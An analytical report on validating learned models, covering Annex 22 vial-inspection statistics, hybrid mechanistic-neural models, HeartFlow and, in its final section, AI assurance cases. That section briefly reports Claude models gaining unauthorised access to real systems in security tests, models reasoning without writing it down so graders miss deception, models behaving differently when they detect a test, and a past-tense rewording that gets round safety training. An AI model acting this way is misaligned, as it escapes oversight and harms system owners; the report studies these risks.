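Each subgroup in the test has to be large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence". The drafters set no number, so the company has to calculate one. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that the network detects at least 99% of cracked vials on one line. If the true detection rate were exactly 99%, the chance of detecting all of n cracked vials would be 0.99ⁿ. The company needs that chance to be 5% or less:

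n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 cracked vials, and the network has to detect every one. For ten subgroups, it needs 2,990 defective vials.

Even a very good network would probably fail this test. A network that detects 99.9% of defects has a 74% chance of a perfect score in one subgroup, but only a 5% chance in all ten. The company can raise the chance of passing by testing more vials and allowing a few misses.

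| Misses allowed per subgroup | Defective vials per subgroup | Total for ten subgroups | Chance that a network with 99.9% detection passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,280 | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 92% |

The company has to choose a row before the test, because the process expert must define the acceptance criteria in advance.

Collecting the vials is harder than doing the calculation. If one vial in 10,000 has a crack, the company would have to check about three million vials to find 299 cracked ones. Photographing one cracked vial 299 times would not help, because the calculation assumes independent vials. The company would probably have to damage some on purpose. The drafters discourage generated test data, such as AI-made images, but don't address deliberately damaged vials. An inspector could reasonably ask whether the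 damage resembles real defects.

The labels also need checking, for example by several experts or by laboratory tests. If three of the 299 "cracked" vials are actually sound, a network that correctly accepts them will fail the test. If the labels come only from ordinary visual inspection, defects that people tend to overlook won't be labeled as defects in the test.

### Matching the process the model replaces

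Under the draft's "No decrease" clause, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to know how many defects its human inspectors find. Drapeau (2026) observes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this.

A small study would leave the inspectors' detection rate too uncertain to serve as a target. If they find 90 of 100 defective vials, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 82% to 95%. A company that set its target at the lower end could replace its inspectors with a much worse network.

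The drafters also leave open whether the rule applies to each subgroup. For example, inspectors might find 95% of cracks and 70% of particles, while the network finds 99% of cracks and 68% of particles. If the two defects are equally common, the network does better on average (83.5% against 82.5%) but misses more particles. Applying the rule to each subgroup would prevent this.

The engineering society ISPE (2025) objected that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. That may be true of a system that controls a bioreactor in a new way. For vials, the company can make the comparison by giving the same set to the inspectors and the network.

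### Keeping test data away from the developers

The draft is strictest about the independence of test data. A company may collect the data after training the model or set them aside before training starts. If it sets them aside, nobody who develops or trains the model may ever have access to them. The company must keep the data in one controlled place, with no copies elsewhere, and log every access and change. Developers also can't use a vial in the final test if they used it for training, unless its features are independent.

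Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model. If an organisation can't arrange this, someone who has seen the data may work only alongside a colleague who hasn't. This safeguard is weak because the colleague can't tell what the other person remembers. Someone who knows that the test contains many hairline cracks could add more examples of them to the training data without giving a reason.

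The company also has to record how many times it has used each set of test data. Suppose it tests five versions of the network on the same 299 vials, and each version detects exactly 99% of cracks. Each has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be about 22%. The company has to investigate and justify any failure to meet the criteria, but the draft sets no limit on attempts and doesn't require fresh vials after a failure. An inspector could use the record to ask for a new set.

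ISPE accepts the principle of independent test data but wants to delete the detailed instructions, which it says may be very difficult to apply. The instructions are worth keeping, because an inspector can check an access log but not a general assurance of independence. Their main weakness is that they let the company hold its own test data. The scientists who validated the CiPA heart model proposed a secret list of new test drugs, but Annex 22 gives no outside body a comparable role.

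### Which features drove the decision

During testing, the system must record which input features contributed to a decision, and someone must review those features before approving the results. The draft suggests heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, and two methods called LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values. In principle, the calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

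With these methods, a reviewer might discover that a network rejects vials because of the colour of the tray. But the explanation of one decision doesn't show how the network would treat a different vial. For example, one network might reject any vial that has a dark speck or a spot of glare from the lamp, while another rejects only vials that have both. Both networks would reject a vial with a speck and glare, but only the first would reject a vial with glare alone.

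Network A rejects a vial that has a speck or glare, while network B rejects a vial only if it has both. For a vial with both, the calculation adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over the two possible orders. Only the first feature added changes network A's output from 0 to 1, and only the second changes network B's, so each feature scores ½ in both networks. The reviewer sees identical explanations, even though network B would accept a vial with a speck and no glare. Testing specks under different lighting would reveal the difference.

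Drapeau considers SHAP and LIME useful for models with a tractable relationship between inputs and outputs, but not for large language models. A language model can give a plausible account of its answer that doesn't match the computation behind it. IFPMA suggests that "interpretability", meaning an understanding of what an output means in its context, might be enough in manufacturing. That would remove a useful check for faults like the one with the tray. But feature records are weak evidence that a network works, so the subgroup tests have to provide that proof.

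### Undecided vials and human review

When a model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it report "undecided" instead of making an unreliable prediction. A person would then inspect the vial. The drafters don't explain how to count undecided vials, although this can determine whether a network passes. Suppose the network rejects 269 of 299 cracked vials and marks the other 30 as undecided. It has accepted no cracked vials, but if inspectors find only 85% of those 30, four or five will get through, and the combined detection rate will be about 98.5%. The company should therefore test the network and the inspectors together, as the FDA's draft asks.

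A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. But it then has to define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would in any manual process, and keep records. For critical processes, the person may have to check every output. Bhandari considers these requirements harder to meet than those for testing the model, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently. The incident tool also shows that reviewing every output is not always enough.

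### After the model goes into use

The company has to assess any change to the model, the process or the objects the model inspects, and either retest the model or fully justify not doing so. Glass from a new supplier would count as a change. The company can retrain a "static" network, but the network can't retrain itself during production. Unlike EMA's proposed maintenance protocols, the draft contains no procedure for agreeing on updates with regulators in advance.

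Staff also have to monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs still match the original description. Counting rejected vials is not enough, because the count falls both when the line produces fewer cracks and when deteriorating lighting causes the network to miss them. Running a set of known defective vials through the system at regular intervals would distinguish these two causes.

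### The dispute over banning whole technologies

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Much of the criticism concerned the exclusion of adaptive and generative models. ISPE argues that companies should be able to use such models in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It also considers the division into critical and non-critical uses too crude, and points out that the draft never defines "direct impact". The Finnish consortium LifeFactFuture warned in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22* that the rules would weaken Europe's competitive position. That is a reason to consider the economic effects of a ban, but it has no bearing on whether the models are safe.

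Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who is the drafting group's rapporteur, gave reasons for the ban in a talk summarised by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*. Language models produce false information in confident language and tend to give an answer even when they lack the information. Human review may not solve the problem, because people become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Alstrup said the group was considering whether to keep the ban, allow language models with human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails that block or flag bad outputs.

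Drapeau reports that the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 after a company used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

Drapeau also argues that a company that buys a language model can't prove that its test cases were absent from the training data, and that the supplier may change the model without the company noticing. These are good reasons to reject many commercial services, but not all language models. The draft accepts test data collected after training, so a company could use incident reports written after the model's release. The company could also run a model with published weights on its own computers and freeze it. Unreliable confidence scores and explanations would be harder to fix.

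EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions put to experts, including whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of guardrails and oversight, and what evidence would show that guardrails work. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations were to lead all six topics on the open first day. The drafting group then reviewed the contributions in a closed session. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report.

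Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were considering whether to judge models by their impact on products and patients instead of by whether they are deterministic. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but by June it expected publication in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November.

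### How the draft would treat a hybrid

The draft annex doesn't mention hybrid models. It applies to models that gained their functionality "through training with data, rather than being explicitly programmed", which describes only the learned part of a hybrid. The glossary defines machine learning more broadly, as optimising a model's parameters from data. Read literally, this definition includes the blender model in which engineers fit one number, τ. Feature records and separate teams would add little for such a model, but companies may scale the work to the risk.

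In the bioreactor model that uses a network for the growth rate, a company would have no verified labels for that rate. It could test only the predicted cell mass, which depends on both the network and the equations. This would make it hard to apply Annex 22 to the network alone and the ordinary software rules to the equations.

That test can miss a wrong death rate. A feature record would show whether the network relied on temperature or nutrients, but not whether the equations had trained it towards the wrong growth rate. The requirement for subgroups is more useful here because the company could include starved cultures, whose cells hardly grow, so that the decline in cell mass reveals the death rate.

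The ban on adaptive models could also exclude some hybrids. The rules would allow a bioreactor model with a frozen network, because only the network's inputs change during a run. It is less clear whether they would allow Hovione's drying system, which adjusts the parameters of its mechanistic model to match sensor readings. If an inspector treated this as learning in use, Hovione could not use the system for critical decisions unless it held the parameters constant. The model would then be harder to keep accurate when a batch dried unusually slowly.

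## What the cases share and where learned components lack a precedent

Annex 22 is much better suited to a network that inspects vials than to one embedded in a set of equations. The other cases leave a similar gap.

| Case | How risk is graded | Decisive evidence | Who holds the test data | What happens on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH M15 and the FDA's AI draft | Model influence combined with the consequence of a wrong decision | Results that meet criteria set in advance | The developer | FDA: monitoring and retesting; M15: no rules |
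| Simcyp | Three approved contexts of use; each company justifies its own risk threshold | Error analysis on 220 clinical studies, plus a trial of each new drug | Certara, from published studies | New versions don't inherit the qualification automatically |
| FDA reviews of interaction models | Question by question | Clinical trials and worst-case simulations | The company; reviewers also run simulations | The FDA can revise the label |
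| CiPA heart model | No grade; the model is optional supporting evidence | 16 drugs kept out of training | The project; the data are now public | Anything from a brief check to full revalidation |
| European process models | Three classes | Independent batches compared with a reference method | The company | Approved maintenance protocol, or a variation |
| EPA emission models | Two fixed classes, by use | New measurements in the stack | Nobody; testers measure afresh | New certification tests |
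| Annex 22 draft | Critical or non-critical use | Independent test data, by subgroup | The company, out of its developers' reach | Retest, or justify not retesting |

In every case, regulators start from what the model is for and want its output compared with measurements. The cases differ most in who controls the test. For EPA, testers take the measurements on the day of the test, so no developer could have seen them beforehand. In the other cases, the company or project that builds the model usually also keeps the test data, and only Annex 22 has detailed rules for keeping developers away from that data.

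The cases also differ in how closely anyone examined the mechanism. Scientists studied the equations in Simcyp and the CiPA model in detail, but the learned parts of those models are a few constants and three fitted numbers. EPA has approved neural networks, and Annex 22 would allow them, but both rely on testing the output. None of the cases shows a regulator accepting a neural network inside a set of physical equations after testing how the two interact.

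In *Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling*, a review centred on doses for children, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that developers of such models should not assume the equations' good record will count in the network's favour. Regulators came to trust PBPK models because they could inspect the mechanism, trace each input to its source and compare predictions with clinical data. A network added to the same model needs its own assessment for the intended use, as the bioreactor equation illustrates.

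### Two sets of rates that fit equally well

In dX/dt = (μ − k)X, suppose the measured cell mass grows at a net rate of 0.25 per hour. A growth rate of 0.30 and a death rate of 0.05 fit the data perfectly. So do 0.35 and 0.10. Then a change in the process halves growth and leaves the death rate alone:

- 0.30/2 − 0.05 = 0.10 per hour
- 0.35/2 − 0.10 = 0.075 per hour

After a day, the cell mass would be 11 times its starting value according to one model and six times according to the other. The original data give no reason to prefer either model.

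This is a problem of **identifiability**, which is whether data can determine a model's parameters. Zhang and Xu distinguish structural identifiability, where perfect measurements would determine a parameter's value, from practical identifiability, where the real data, with their noise and gaps, determine it closely enough to be useful.

The bioreactor fails the structural test. Its solution is

ln X = ln X₀ + (μ − k)t

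where X₀ is the starting cell mass. Adding 0.05 to both rates leaves X unchanged at every moment, so more measurements of X under the same conditions can't help. Counting dead cells as well would make k structurally identifiable, but noisy counts might only narrow it to between 0.03 and 0.07. The net rate after halving growth is (0.25 − k)/2, so the prediction would then lie between 0.09 and 0.11. That may be good enough for planning a harvest.

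The problem is harder to fix when a network supplies the growth rate μ, because the same shift can affect all of the network's outputs, and training on a wider range of conditions would not reveal the error. One solution is to force the network to return zero when there is no nutrient, so that the death rate can be measured in a starved culture.

Reviewers disagree about how much meaning the mechanistic constants keep. Baran and Gaburro write that clearance keeps its pharmacological meaning when a developer adds a network to the elimination equation, but this is true only if the network can't imitate elimination. If training sets clearance 20% too low and the network supplies the missing elimination, the curve still fits. Zhang and Xu are more cautious. They prefer the term "mechanism-inspired" to "mechanism-preserving" because a network can satisfy every physical constraint and still rely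 on a correlation with no biological basis.

### Should regulators require identifiability?

Supporters of such a requirement at EMA's October 2025 workshop wanted it to cover both kinds of identifiability. Their slogan, EMA reports, was "think before you fit". Opponents replied that parameters the data can't determine are sometimes a feature rather than a flaw. Overall, participants leaned towards disclosure.

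Disclosure is a better rule for hybrids than a requirement to identify every parameter, which would exclude almost any neural network, including the one with 1,362 adjustable parameters that imitated a simple oscillator. The disclosure needs to tell reviewers whether the data determine the quantity that the network passes to the equations, and whether the decision depends on that quantity. They don't need to know individual weights. For example, the net rate is enough to predict tomorrow's cell mass in an unchanged process, but not the effect of an additive that slows growth. For that prediction, a regulator should insist on separate evidence for μ or k.

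The same model could therefore pass for one use and fail for another, which fits how M15 grades risk. EMA may soon write a general guideline on mechanistic models. Officials at the workshop outlined one that would cover structural identifiability, uncertainty and the reporting of code and data. Participants also said that companies and regulators would need new ways to work together to review models with thousands of parameters.

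### What recent hybrids have achieved

Published hybrids of PBPK models and machine learning mostly address an earlier stage of drug development than the models that regulators review. *Application of Machine Learning and Mechanistic Modeling to Predict Intravenous Pharmacokinetic Profiles* (Jia, Teutonico and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems for predicting a drug's concentration in human blood without the usual laboratory and animal tests. The researchers collected measured concentration curves for about 800 compounds. One system combined machine learning with a PBPK model, and the other used two stages of machine learning to predict the curve directly. Dermawan and colleagues describe the hybrid's learned part as a neural network that serves as a fast substitute within the PBPK workflow.

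On 106 test drugs, the two systems predicted AUC and peak concentration within twofold for 40–60% of drugs and within fivefold for 80–90%. This accuracy may be acceptable for choosing which compounds to make next, but not for choosing a dose. The ranges cover both systems together, so they don't show whether the PBPK equations improved the predictions.

In *Hybrid Mechanistic–Neural Modeling of Concentration-Time Dynamics Generalizes Human Pharmacokinetics Prediction*, Badkul, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept more of the mechanism. Their model, PK-MUSE, treats the body as two compartments. Neural networks adjust, within set bounds, how fast the drug leaves the body and moves between the compartments. The team tested the model on chemical structures unlike those in training and on more recent data, which is much harder than a random split. Its typical error in predicted exposure was 26.2% lower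 than that of PK-Sim, an established PBPK program, and 45.2% lower than that of a deep-learning compartmental model, but only 7.2% lower than that of a leading machine-learning model without mechanistic equations.

Badkul and colleagues also examined the learned corrections and concluded that the simple model was wrong mainly about distribution, not elimination. Examining the corrections is a useful way to find faults in a mechanistic model. But both processes affect how fast a drug disappears from the blood, so the conclusion depends on whether blood data alone can separate their effects.

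Other results are weaker. *Hybrid AI PBPK framework for end to end pharmacokinetic prediction from SMILES* describes a system that starts from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structure, and reports that 10.1–40.0% of the system's predictions were within twofold. In a comparison on nine drugs, the system predicted clearance within twofold for four and PK-Sim for one. According to Baran and Gaburro, adding machine learning to scaling by body weight raised the share of clearance predictions within twofold in farm animals from about 51% to 61%.

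Flexible networks also overfit in practice. *A Bayesian neural ordinary differential equations framework* reports signs of overfitting in a hybrid that predicts how chemical mixtures affect survival. Holding out entire time series for validation, instead of random time points, gave the best results. Random points are an easier test, like the random split of the gas-turbine data. Baran and Gaburro recommend keeping to standard models in early trials with fewer than 20 to 30 subjects and few blood samples.

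Few developers test their models on outside data. Zhang and Xu graded 13 studies and found that three reported validation on data from outside the development setting. One of those three, a model of the epilepsy drug lacosamide, has no learned component, and Zhang and Xu write elsewhere in the review that nobody compared its predictions for children with measured concentrations. So only two of the nine studies that used machine learning reported outside validation. The search was targeted rather than systematic, so the true share could differ.

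Conventional models have the same weakness. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* reviews 115 studies of dosing models for a drug that prevents organ rejection. Most of the studies did not use machine learning, and only ten included external validation. When researchers tested 16 of the conventional models on new patients, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 30% of the measured value. Accuracy improved when the models could use two or three earlier blood levels from the same patient.

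### HeartFlow: learned images and calculated blood flow

The nearest precedent is HeartFlow's software, a medical device that estimates whether a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow to the heart. Doctors can measure this directly by threading a pressure sensor into the artery and dividing the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure before it. This ratio is the fractional flow reserve (FFR), and a value of 0.80 or less usually counts as a significant restriction.

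HeartFlow calculates the FFR from a CT scan instead. According to Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the 2025 filing, deep-learning algorithms build a three-dimensional model of the arteries, and the software then simulates blood flow and pressure. The learned part supplies the input to the mechanistic part.

Correct physics can't compensate for errors in the artery's reconstructed shape. For smooth flow through a narrow tube, resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the diameter. If the image analysis underestimates the diameter of a narrowing by 10%, the calculated resistance rises by a factor of 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52. If the true pressure loss is 16% (an FFR of 0.84), the software would calculate a loss of 24% at the same flow (an FFR of 0.76), and a harmless narrowing would appear significant.

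The FDA first authorised the software on 26 November 2014, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN130045*. The agency's rules for this type of device mostly concern the final measurements. The company must show how well these measurements perform across the intended range of scanners, fix any cutoff before validation, test repeatability and report how many images the software rejects, according to Innolitics' *HEARTFLOW FFRCT*.

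HeartFlow tested version 2.0 as a whole against pressure measurements inside the artery, on trial data not used in development. Innolitics gives an accuracy of 80.0%. The software identified 87.8% of significant narrowings and correctly cleared 76.4% of the others. These figures imply that about 32% of cases were significant, so roughly 63% of positive results and 93% of negative results were correct. They don't show whether the false alarms came from the artery model or the flow simulation.

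The company has also tested some parts separately. In 2019 it added a faster flow calculation and compared it with the existing full simulation, according to Innolitics. For the 2025 version, it tested the learned analysis of plaque, the fatty deposits in artery walls, on 583 lesions from 100 patients (Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis*). Because plaque analysis is a separate output, good results there don't show that the artery model used for the flow simulation has the right diameters.

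The public evidence for that artery model is thinner. Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis* for the October 2022 clearance names deep learning as the method behind the FFR result but lists no acceptance criteria or test set size. According to Innolitics, the filing's public summary mentions stress and repeatability tests. A repeatability test would catch software that measures the same artery differently each time, but not software that always measures it as 10% too narrow. HeartFlow may have given the FDA more evidence than the summary contains.

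This gap matters because, after the first authorisation, a company can get FDA clearance for a new version by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2018 the FDA cleared a changed version of HeartFlow's software without new clinical data, relying on the previous version's validation (Innolitics). That is reasonable for a small change, but if a company replaced the method that draws the arteries, an old comparison with pressure measurements would no longer apply to the whole system.

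HeartFlow is therefore a precedent for combining learned and mechanistic parts, and for testing the combination against a trusted measurement. It is a weaker precedent for a network inside an equation, because the quantity such a network learns can be harder to check. Doctors can see an artery's diameter on the scan and measure it with an ultrasound probe inside the vessel, but nobody can directly observe a culture's growth rate separately from its death rate.

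### What a test for hybrids would need

A developer should test each part of a hybrid model separately, test the whole model, and test the learned part on inputs outside its training range. No regulator in the seven cases required all three.

Separate tests are necessary because the mechanistic equations can hide or magnify an error in the learned component. In Zhang and Xu's example, the kidneys account for about 40% of the clearance of the drug lacosamide. If a model underestimates kidney function by 20%, its predicted total clearance is 8% too low and its predicted exposure is 8.7% too high (1/0.92 − 1). A comparison with measured blood levels could easily miss that error. For a drug cleared only by the kidneys, the same mistake would make predicted exposure 25% too high. A company that validated the learned component only against lacosamide blood levels could therefore miss an error that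 would be serious for its next drug.

The error allowed in the learned part should depend on how that error affects the decision. An error of 10% might be harmless in kidney function but not in the diameter of an artery. For the bioreactor, the developer could count live and dead cells to estimate μ and k, compare μ with the network's output, and test the equation by putting in the measured rates. If the rates cannot be measured independently, the developer should report the prediction for every plausible split between growth and death. Large AI models usually have no mechanistic part to test in this way.

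**Joint tests** should use complete batches or patients excluded from training. At least one test should change one process without changing the other. In the bioreactor, a run with growth halved would distinguish the two models within hours. After ten hours, one predicts 2.7 times the starting cell mass and the other 2.1 times, a 28% difference that an ordinary cell count should detect. Without such a change, both models would predict the same result for a run of any length.

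Zhang and Xu also propose testing the conventional model and the learned one on the same data and criteria, and comparing them by age group. If the learned model does no better where the conventional one is weakest, its extra complexity isn't justified. They found no such comparison for epilepsy drugs in children. An overall average is not enough, as with the subgroups of vials under Annex 22. In one conventional model of the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine, 53% of measurements of the active metabolite fell within a range that should have contained 90%. The share reached about 86% only after the researchers excluded 15 of the 41 children.

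**Tests outside the training range** should measure how quickly the error grows and whether the model issues a warning. If the bioreactor network learned from cultures at 33 to 37 °C, the developer could run new ones at 31 and 39 °C. Zhang and Xu point out that the network's uncertainty estimates are calibrated only to the training data and may be too narrow elsewhere, so they are not enough on their own. Baran and Gaburro's audit checklist for hybrids includes a check for unfamiliar inputs.

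Bounds like those in PK-MUSE can limit the damage when that check fails. Suppose the bioreactor's equations give a growth rate of 0.30 and a network may adjust it by at most 20%. With a death rate of 0.05, the net rate must lie between 0.19 and 0.31, whatever the network outputs. A reviewer can decide in advance whether the process would be safe at both ends of that range. But the guarantee holds only if the death rate and the equations are right, so the developer still has to test them separately.

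## Which practices carry over to assurance cases for AI systems

A developer who has tested a model's parts, the whole model and its behaviour outside the training range still has to show that the results, taken together, mean the system is safe. Engineers do this with an assurance case, called a safety case when it concerns safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry and health care later adopted them. AI developers have begun to write them too. Four practices from the regulation of medicines could strengthen these cases, though some work only for AI systems that do a limited job.

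### How an assurance case is built

Suppose a hospital wants a learned model to help decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Its assurance case starts with a **claim**, such as "Urgent patients will not wait longer than they do now." An **argument** then splits this claim into three smaller ones: the model recognises urgent patients at least as well as nurses do, nurses can overrule it, and staff will notice if it gets worse. The argument also explains why these three are enough to support the main claim. Each smaller claim needs **evidence**, such as test results on past patients.

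The hospital also lists what safety engineers call **defeaters**, which are doubts that could undermine the argument. One is that busy nurses may stop questioning the model. The hospital can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system, or record it as a remaining risk and decide whether to accept it.

Writers of AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template in which evidence directly supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor tools. The argument has to rule out the second explanation, since an attacker may have better tools.

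### How developers and the UK institute use them

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. It applies the term "safety case" to training as well as deployment. Its researchers have since published several templates and sketches of such cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

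Many of the early examples are inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming (pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge) for its Gemini 2.5 model. Inability arguments suit general-purpose models because an inability applies to every use of the model.

Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability stop working once it gains that ability, as has already happened with hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards against hacking, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A safety case for such a model has to show that its safeguards will hold or that it won't misuse its skills, and both are harder to show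 than inability.

Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that most AI safety cases argue a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of design decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of its safety case. Their criticism is fair, but it assumes that AI developers know which design decisions make a model safe.

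### A narrow context of use

The main claim of an assurance case would state a narrow context of use by naming the task, the users, the setting and the people who check the output. The M15 assessment table, which drug companies fill in for each question a model helps to answer, shows how much the assessment depends on that context. The table below is filled in for two invented examples, the hospital's triage model and a general-purpose coding agent that writes and runs software for a user.

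| M15 row | Triage model | General-purpose coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which adults arriving at this emergency department need a doctor within ten minutes? | No single question: users ask for anything from a corrected typo to a new payment system |
| Context of use | Suggests an urgency level from age, symptoms and vital signs; a nurse also assesses every patient | Reads, writes and runs code on whatever systems the user connects |
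| Model influence | Medium, because the nurse's assessment also counts | Low if an engineer checks every change, high if the agent acts alone |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High: someone having a heart attack could wait too long | Anything from a failed test to the loss of a company's data |
| Model risk | High, going by the higher of the two ratings | Low to high, depending on the task |
| Model impact | Medium: the model joins an established procedure | Unclear, because there is no standard approach to compare it with |
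| Technical criteria | Misses fewer than 1% of urgent patients, as judged by doctors who review the records later | No fixed set of tasks to sample, and often no agreed correct answer |

The hospital can gather the evidence to support its 1% limit on missed urgent patients. The model must flag about 300 urgent patients without missing any, much as the vial manufacturer needed 299 cracked vials. If 200 adults arrive each day and 2% are urgent, collecting 300 urgent cases would take 75 days. The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that rated every patient urgent would pass this test.

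The table's first row doesn't work for the coding agent, and the same problem affects the later rows. M15 recommends a separate table for each question, so the developer would need one for every kind of task. The developer could instead rate the agent by its most dangerous task, but then correcting a typo would require as much evidence as changing a payment system.

The influence row has a different problem, because M15 assumes that people weigh a model's output alongside other evidence before they decide. An agent can delete a database before anyone has reviewed that decision. Requiring an engineer to approve each risky action would restore the review, provided the engineer checks each action before approving it.

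A narrow context works for medicines because regulators decide one question at a time and the models do only one kind of thing. EMA makes users of the Simcyp drug-interaction simulator responsible for checking that each prediction falls within the qualified uses. A careless user may apply it outside those uses, but the simulator will still only calculate drug concentrations. By contrast, a user can move a coding agent into a new context by typing one sentence.

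The condition therefore holds for the triage model but not for the coding agent as released. A customer can partly restore the condition. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries this for a fictional company whose robots work beside people. The company wanted to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, at first for general use.

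The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's scheming case but found defeaters it could not answer. It then limited the agent to the product development team and added controls to the company's software development process. It still had too little evidence about the new controls, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. This was a 12-week exercise with an imaginary company, so it shows how a case can develop but doesn't establish whether the controls would work.

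Barrett and colleagues also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models. Developers do not currently provide such safety cases. The robot company knows its factory but can't see how the developer trained the agent. A drug company that builds on Simcyp can at least ask for the summaries behind its drug files.

A developer can also define the context of a general-purpose system statistically, by sampling the mix of ways people use it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. The results support a claim about the average conversation.

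An average failure rate may not reflect the risk to a particular customer. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations could be 1 in 10 for users who account for one conversation in 10,000. The mix of conversations also changes when a model gains new tools or attracts new users.

### Evidence scaled to risk, and the problem of rare harms

AI developers already scale some precautions to risk. Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels to the safety integrity levels that engineers set for industrial equipment. The AI levels depend mainly on what a model can do, whereas M15 grades the decision that a model supports. An assurance case could assign a capability level to the whole model and an M15-style grade to each use.

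Scaling the required evidence to a model's risk works for medicines because a company with a riskier model can usually collect enough extra evidence, such as another trial or more production batches. For severe harms from AI, collecting enough evidence can be impractical.

The calculation for the cracked vials leads to a general rule. For a small failure rate p, the chance of n trials without a failure is about e^(−pn), and it is 5% or less when

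pn ≥ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

So if n representative trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A developer can generate 300,000 chat replies fairly easily. If each trial is a one-hour coding task, 300,000 trials take 34 years of running time, though many can run at once. A single failure raises the number of trials required from 300,000 to about 474,000.

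The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues used another AI model as the grader, and it often relied on the tested model's written reasoning when checking for deceptive behaviour. That evidence may be getting weaker, since Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

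Trials can't be assumed to be representative when attackers look for the inputs that cause failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Thousands of ordinary conversations might never include such a request. Models may also detect a test and behave differently, so good results may not carry over to real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

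Williams and colleagues accept that their method will probably miss the rarest failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

Testing only the tasks that can lead to a disaster could save a lot of work. Suppose that these are the 1% of tasks that give a coding agent administrator rights. Testing 3,000 of them without a failure bounds their failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and therefore the overall rate at 1 in 100,000. Reaching the same overall bound by sampling from all tasks would take 300,000 trials. The developer must separately defend the assumption that the other 99% of tasks cannot lead to a disaster.

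Drug developers also face rare harms, but for one of them, the arrhythmia torsade de pointes, they have the CiPA heart model. AI developers have no comparable model of how a disaster would arise inside a neural network. Requiring more evidence for higher risks therefore works well for AI failures that are common enough to count, but poorly for the harms that worry people most.

### Criteria fixed before testing

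Writing the test plan in advance is the easiest practice to copy. Before running anything, the developer writes down the test, the number of trials, the pass mark and what happens after a failure, and dates the document. For the coding agent, the plan might state that the company will release it only if it deletes no data without permission in 300,000 tasks sampled from last month's use.

Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and registered three hypotheses before looking at how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in use. One hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat assuming no change from the previous model. They were better for 11 of the 20 kinds, but their average score was not better, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). Without a registered scoring rule, the researchers could have reported the 11 better forecasts as a success.

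The arrangement had two limits. First, the predictions used a method that the team had improved after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone inspected the outcomes. Second, the hypotheses were about forecast quality and included no misbehaviour rate that would have stopped the release.

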